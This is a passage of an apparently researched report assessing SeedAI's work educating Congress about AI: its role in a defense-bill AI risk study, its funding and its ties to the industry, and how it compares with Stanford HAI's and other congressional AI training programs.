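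They chose the NDAA because most proposals never become law on their own. Carson thought the amendment needed a very specific question, so they asked whether the Pentagon could understand the risks of several language models interacting with each other on top of decision support systems, the software that helps commanders choose what to do. They asked about a "contested environment", where an enemy is trying to interfere, because that is the hardest test of a system's security.

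To answer the question, someone has to check whether each model is safe by itself, then whether it is still safe when it relies on important military data, and then what happens when the models affect one another. The last check is the least obvious, because a model may pass every test alone and still act on a bad recommendation from another model.

Carson talked to several members of Congress over about three years. In 2017 and 2018, he recalled, nobody knew what he was talking about. He and his allies eventually decided that the best place for the work was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the military's most experimental research. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had already asked about the subject, agreed to push the amendment.

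The measure almost passed, Carson said, but DARPA, which would have had to do the work, objected. Carson had spent his time explaining the technology to members and learned too late that the agency prefers to choose its own projects, dislikes instructions from Congress, and has little interest in problems that others have already worked on.

An attempt the following year also failed. By the third year, when the Senate began its AI Insight Forums, more people were thinking about AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence, and the idea was easier to explain. Supporters now directed the amendment to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office instead of DARPA, and it passed.

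The forums began in 2023, so the three years Carson described probably ran from 2021 to 2023. If so, he had the idea while at TechFreedom but did much of the work in Congress after he founded SeedAI.

Carson did not name the bill or section, but a close match is Section 1545 of the *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*, which Congress enacted in December 2023. It required a study of weaknesses in military uses of AI, covering individual AI models, the interactions of multiple AI applications, and decision support systems "used in a contested environment". The study also had to consider how interactions could make new and unexpected behavior harder to detect. The section refers to AI applications and "foundational" models but does not name language models.

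The change of office is more complicated than Carson's short version. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill that included the study, cosponsored by Chuck Schumer, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, according to U.S. Congress' *To require a report on artificial intelligence regulation*. The same four senators hosted the Insight Forums. Potomac Officers Club's *Senate FY2024 NDAA Amendments Require Department of Defense to Address AI Threats* reported that their amendments put the digital and AI office in charge but required it to work with DARPA and other agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Emerging Technology*, also lists the study as that office's job.

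The final law assigned the study to the Secretary of Defense and did not mention DARPA. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer had to brief Congress on the early findings within 180 days, and the full report was due within a year. Carson recalled the same two deadlines and complained that waiting periods like these are built into the system.

These documents support the main points of his story. Congress ordered a study of the problem he described, and the Senate's version replaced DARPA with the digital and AI office as the lead. But the documents don't mention Carson or SeedAI, and Carson is the only source for Khanna's part in the effort.

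Carson later heard that DARPA had started a program on the problem anyway. He believed this was largely because he and his allies had kept raising it for three years, but he also said nobody had told him about the program at the time, so he may have been guessing about the cause. DARPA could have become interested for its own reasons as AI agents improved.

Carson concluded that advocates should start early, before companies have a large stake in the outcome. He contrasted his amendment with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had strongly opposed because it affected an existing industry. But starting early also means explaining a risk that listeners have not yet seen for themselves. His amendment became law only after AI agents had begun to make the problem familiar.

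## How good a source of AI knowledge has SeedAI been for Congress?

No member of Congress, aide, reporter or researcher appears to have published a direct judgment of SeedAI's teaching. The closest is a summary by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, of a 2025 talk it hosted, in which Carson discussed his defense bill amendment. FAR.AI credited his advocacy with persuading DARPA, the military research agency, to act. But FAR.AI had invited him to speak and seems to have relied on his own account, and it was crediting his advocacy to an agency rather than his teaching of lawmakers.

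Aides have little reason to publicly review the people who brief them, so the lack of such reviews doesn't count against SeedAI. But it means anyone judging SeedAI has to rely on indirect evidence.

### Signs of SeedAI's standing in Congress

The AI Caucus continued to work with SeedAI after the 2022 forums. It brought Carson in to help teach its March 2023 primer and supported the red-teaming challenge that summer. Leaders from both parties announced the forums, so neither party seems to have regarded SeedAI as partisan.

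This is good evidence that the Caucus's leaders trusted SeedAI and found it useful to work with, but weaker evidence of what their colleagues learned. A group with no staff of its own will value a partner that can find speakers and attract an audience, even if attendees forget most of what they hear. Carson had also worked for one of those leaders.

Senators have asked SeedAI to address them at least twice. Carson spoke at the second AI Insight Forum in 2023, and in 2024 Wilson thanked the Democratic chairman and the top Republican of a Senate subcommittee for the invitation to testify. Senators choose speakers for many reasons, such as hearing from different interests, and Wilson had a personal story about retraining that few policy experts could tell. The invitations show that senators thought SeedAI had something to contribute, but they don't show that the senators understood AI better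 afterward.

The forums did lead to a result that SeedAI wanted. Wagstaff (2025), a computer scientist and former Senate fellow, described them as sessions only for senators and staff that led to a policy roadmap. The roadmap backed the NAIRR, which Carson had asked senators to fund in full. On this evidence, though, Carson can't claim much of the credit, because he was one of many speakers and Congress itself had created the task force behind the NAIRR plan.

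SeedAI's own measure is Carson's count of "hundreds of lawmakers and policymakers". "Policymakers" could include congressional aides, agency officials and state legislators, and Carson didn't say whether someone who attended three events counted once or three times. Even an exact figure would only measure attendance. In its 2024 tax return, SeedAI reported bringing together students, legislators, creative workers, industry leaders and researchers but gave no numbers, according to the copy on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit filings.

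Federal science officials also seem to trust SeedAI to run a serious meeting. The National Science Foundation helped support the AI Ready America workshop, and the only organizers listed were SeedAI employees. But SeedAI said the participants came from federal agencies, state and local governments, industry, philanthropy, universities and civil society, and did not mention Congress.

SeedAI has not published any measure of what aides learned from its work with Congress. That would require asking aides what they knew before and after a session, or checking months later whether they could use what they had learned.

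### Who pays for SeedAI

SeedAI reported contributions of $70,000 for 2021, $203,000 for 2022, about $1.5 million for 2023 and about $2.6 million for 2024. All of its 2024 income came from private gifts and grants. It reported no government grants and no fees for its services, which supports Carson's claim that SeedAI has nothing to sell.

Most of SeedAI's donors are unknown. Charities must report their large donors to the tax authorities, but the public copy of SeedAI's return omits the names and amounts, so it doesn't show whether any AI company gave money.

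The return does show that SeedAI relied heavily on large donors. A charity has to calculate how much each private donor gave beyond 2 percent of its total support, which for SeedAI was about $87,000. From 2021 through 2024, these excess amounts added up to $1.7 million, or 39 percent of everything SeedAI received. The true share from large donors was higher, because this calculation leaves out the first $87,000 from each of them and all gifts from government bodies and publicly supported charities.

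The best-known funder is Open Philanthropy. Besides the $1.5 million grant that partly funded a policy shop, it recommended $1,610,178 for general support in March 2025. That equals 62 percent of SeedAI's 2024 income, though SeedAI may have spread the money over more than a year. According to Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* (2025), the grant supports work on policy for testing and evaluating AI, and on "differential development", or speeding up technologies that reduce risks or help society withstand them.

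Open Philanthropy made both grants as part of its program on potential risks from advanced AI. A funder with that focus has views about what Congress should worry about, and SeedAI would lose a lot of money if such a large donor left. An aide could reasonably wonder whether SeedAI talks about AI testing because its funder cares about it.

The timing suggests that Open Philanthropy's grants did not lead SeedAI to support regional centers for testing AI. Carson argued for such centers in October 2022, and SeedAI took in far too little money that year for either grant to have begun. Open Philanthropy probably chose SeedAI partly because the two already agreed. The grants could still affect which of SeedAI's interests get the most staff time.

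Carson also has money at stake, because SeedAI still owed him $411,669 of a $426,298 loan for capital at the end of 2024. SeedAI owed $123,005 more than it owned then. The loan was larger than all the donations SeedAI received in its first two years, so Carson took a considerable personal risk. His money may have made SeedAI less dependent on companies while it was getting started, but he now has a financial reason to keep donors happy, because SeedAI needs their money to repay him. The board approved the loan, and there is a written agreement.

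SeedAI was also small for the amount it was trying to do. In 2024 it had seven employees and spent $2.3 million, including $389,056 on events for all its audiences. It did not separately report what it spent on teaching Congress.

### Ties to the AI industry

Carson's career at Nvidia is the most obvious reason to question his independence. The NAIRR would have to provide a lot of computing power, and Nvidia's platform dominated AI training. If Congress had followed his advice and funded the NAIRR in full, his former employer would probably have sold many of the chips.

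That doesn't make the advice wrong. Almost any plan to give university researchers more computing power would have helped Nvidia at the time, and many people with no connection to it supported the NAIRR. SeedAI also reported in its 2024 return that no unrelated organization had paid its officers or directors for their work at SeedAI. Carson's experience at Nvidia is also part of what he has to offer. It is sensible for members and staff to take his technical explanations seriously and get a second opinion on spending.

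SeedAI also depends on AI companies for some of its programs. They supplied the models for the DEF CON challenge, and most of the organizations listed on the invitation to the first AI Across America forum were companies. SeedAI advertised both AI company leaders and members of Congress for its 2025 program at South by Southwest. Through these nonprofit programs, lawmakers heard from companies they might regulate.

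There was a good reason for this at DEF CON, since nobody can test a company's private model without the company's permission. The exercise also invited thousands of people to find faults in the companies' products, which corporate sponsors don't normally want from an event. More recently, most of the partners for SeedAI's Birmingham event were universities and local organizations, and none was a major AI developer.

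Carson told his 2022 audience that SeedAI's mission was "inherently designed to be a public and private cooperative", and that he would happily praise a company that put a hundred million dollars into a good local plan. He said some companies go to a nonprofit they consider ideologically friendly, ask it to look something over briefly, and then have it publish the result. He thought companies should instead ask whether they had information that would help answer questions a group was already working on. The distinction is useful, although an outsider can't easily tell which of the two is happening.

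### An Anthropic co-founder on the board

In the same talk, Carson recommended what he called the best AI newsletter and said a SeedAI board member wrote it. He didn't give a name, but he almost certainly meant Jack Clark, who was SeedAI's secretary in 2024 and writes Import AI. According to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, the newsletter has more than 100,000 weekly readers. Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of public benefit, and was previously policy director at OpenAI.

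Clark's seat on SeedAI's board is a closer tie to the industry than Carson's old job, because Clark also helps lead Anthropic, one of the companies most affected by AI legislation. Anthropic also supplied a model for the DEF CON challenge and a speaker for the 2025 program in Austin. Clark's views may have reached SeedAI's audience directly as well, because Carson said the organization's YouTube channel carried one of Clark's presentations, about why AI was moving so fast.

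However, Clark was one of six voting board members in 2024. SeedAI didn't pay him, and it estimated that he spent an hour a week on the role. He was a technology journalist before he worked for AI companies, and few people are better placed to tell a small nonprofit what is coming next in AI.

SeedAI counted five of its six board members as independent on its tax form. The form defines independence mainly by whether the nonprofit pays board members or has certain financial dealings with them, so a board member can work for an AI company and still count as independent.

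SeedAI has some protections, including a conflict-of-interest policy since at least its 2021 return (also on Siviq) and, by 2024, an independent audit of its accounts. Its 2024 return describes annual disclosures and regular monitoring of conflicts. To enforce the policy, SeedAI wrote, it requires employees, vendors and collaborators to sign a nondisclosure agreement that includes language about conflicts of interest. This is odd, because nondisclosure agreements are meant to keep information private. SeedAI also stated that it doesn't make its governing documents, conflict policy or financial statements public, so outsiders cannot check what Clark must do when a subject affects Anthropic.

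None of this is evidence that Clark or Anthropic has changed what SeedAI tells Congress. But an aide would want to know about the connection before asking SeedAI to explain, for example, a bill on advanced AI models. SeedAI could address much of the concern by mentioning the connection at the start of a briefing.

### SeedAI's own positions

SeedAI teaches Congress about AI and also recommends policies to it. It has supported the NAIRR for years, and Wilson asked senators to pass three bills in 2024. In 2026 SeedAI endorsed the AI Security and Innovation Act, which aims to help the federal government find and reduce risks in AI systems, improve coordination with industry, and promote secure technology. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists just one other endorser, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies.

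SeedAI's endorsement matters mainly because an aide who asks it to explain AI security is asking an organization that already supports a particular bill on the subject. Agreeing with a trade group about one bill doesn't make SeedAI a voice for industry, since companies and safety advocates can both want secure AI systems.

Carson sees education and influence as closely connected. In 2022 he said that someone who understands a technology early and works out what each side needs can "get ahead of lobbying", because most of the work then happens through the legislative process. He guessed that he had never spent more than about 3 percent of his time lobbying, but said he had no real idea.

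SeedAI reported no lobbying in 2024, the year Wilson asked the Senate to pass the three bills. That may be accurate, because tax rules generally don't count testimony as lobbying when a committee has requested it in writing. Congress therefore can't learn much from "no lobbying" on a tax return about whether a nonprofit wants particular laws.

Carson responded to worries about bias by saying that SeedAI has no shareholders and can change its mind. He called this a luxury that companies don't have, since they must file financial reports and answer to investors. He also thought it made people more willing to work with SeedAI and helped SeedAI learn.

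This is an advantage over a company briefing. Nvidia's lobbyists can't easily tell Congress that the country needs fewer chips, whereas SeedAI could drop its support for the NAIRR without losing any sales. But a nonprofit still has donors and a board, as Carson acknowledged in the board's case. SeedAI also hasn't publicly named a major position it has reversed, and it supported the NAIRR consistently from 2022 through 2024. It may have had no good reason to change.

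### How other organizations teach Congress

The clearest contrast with SeedAI is Stanford HAI, which co-hosted the first AI Across America forum and teaches federal aides at an annual three-day boot camp, most recently from August 10 to 12, 2026. SeedAI took aides to DEF CON for about as long, but they were visiting a hacker conference rather than taking a course. Most of SeedAI's other known events for Congress lasted a day or less.

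Stanford also publishes much more than SeedAI about what it teaches. The booklet for Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has an agenda, eight pages of keynote speakers' biographies and more than 30 pages describing the sessions. Aides and critics who didn't attend can use it to see what the boot camp covered and left out. SeedAI has published agendas for its regional events and written statements to the Senate, but nothing comparable for its briefings.

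Stanford HAI's boot camp is part of a larger teaching program. HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* describes a similar event for state legislative staff and mentions sessions as far away as Cambodia in 2024. SeedAI, with seven employees, can't teach on that scale. It has more to offer when a member wants to know what AI means for a particular community, because it has worked with local colleges and student groups since its early days.

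The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, reached Congress more directly by holding an exhibition on February 24, 2025, in the Rayburn House Office Building, where many members have their offices. Visitors could watch live demonstrations and question the researchers who built them, according to the Center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). Aides could attend between meetings, without flying to Las Vegas or getting approval from the Ethics Committee.

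The center chose the exhibition's demonstrations to draw attention to AI's risks. At DEF CON, participants themselves tried to break the models and could see how often they failed. That was probably a fairer test of the technology, although the organizers still chose the challenges. The exhibition was better suited to busy people.

Other programs have different backers. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, has offered an introduction called AI 101 with Google's support, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a briefing for congressional staff in 2026. Aides can see that Google supports AI 101 and take that into account. That is harder with SeedAI because it keeps its donor list private.

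Stanford's boot camp looks like the better choice for an aide who needs to learn the basics of AI, because it is longer and its content is open to inspection. SeedAI makes more sense as a second source, particularly for an office that wants to meet people in its district who use or study AI.

### The case for expertise inside Congress

Transformer argued in 2026 that Congress should build its own expertise and rely less on industry briefings and outside fellows. Aides would need to know enough to ask good questions, distrust weak answers and notice when a claim that sounds neutral favors one side, without all becoming engineers. Kevin Kosar, of the American Enterprise Institute, thought Congress would benefit from a broker who could help legislators understand "what they're not being told".

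An outside teacher with policies to promote can do only part of that job. SeedAI can explain what a company has left out, but it has less reason to point out the weaknesses in its own proposals. For example, Wilson's 2024 testimony contained a small error about the NAIRR's cost, which an adviser working for the subcommittee could have caught by comparing the request with an earlier page.

Wagstaff's account of the Senate shows what such a person can do. As a fellow, Wagstaff analyzed proposed AI bills, developed new ones, looked for supporters in both parties and trained colleagues to use AI in the office. Wagstaff also met with companies, agencies and constituents to hear what they wanted. Unlike a visiting speaker who explains how a model works, someone in the office can read the bill under consideration and be available when a lobbyist calls.

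Fellowships don't entirely solve the problem of independence. Some critics say too many of them have links to the technology industry. Kosar thought even industry-funded fellowships were broadly good, especially if the fellows stay in government, but he asked why Congress relies on the private sector for knowledge when it could hire its own experts.

To build its own expertise, Congress could revive its old technology office, expand the Government Accountability Office's science team, pay for more committee staff or create an office of specialists in designing regulations. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the old office, thinks a new version would have to work differently because committees have less influence than they did in the 1990s. Germany kept its equivalent office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release.

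These options cost more than letting outsiders teach for free. Graves estimates that a new technology office would cost close to $100 million a year, more than 40 times what SeedAI spent on all its work in 2024. But Congress would get advisers who answer to it and could check what SeedAI, Stanford and the companies tell its members. Members would still need outside teachers, because no office in Congress will know as much about the newest models as the people who build and test them.
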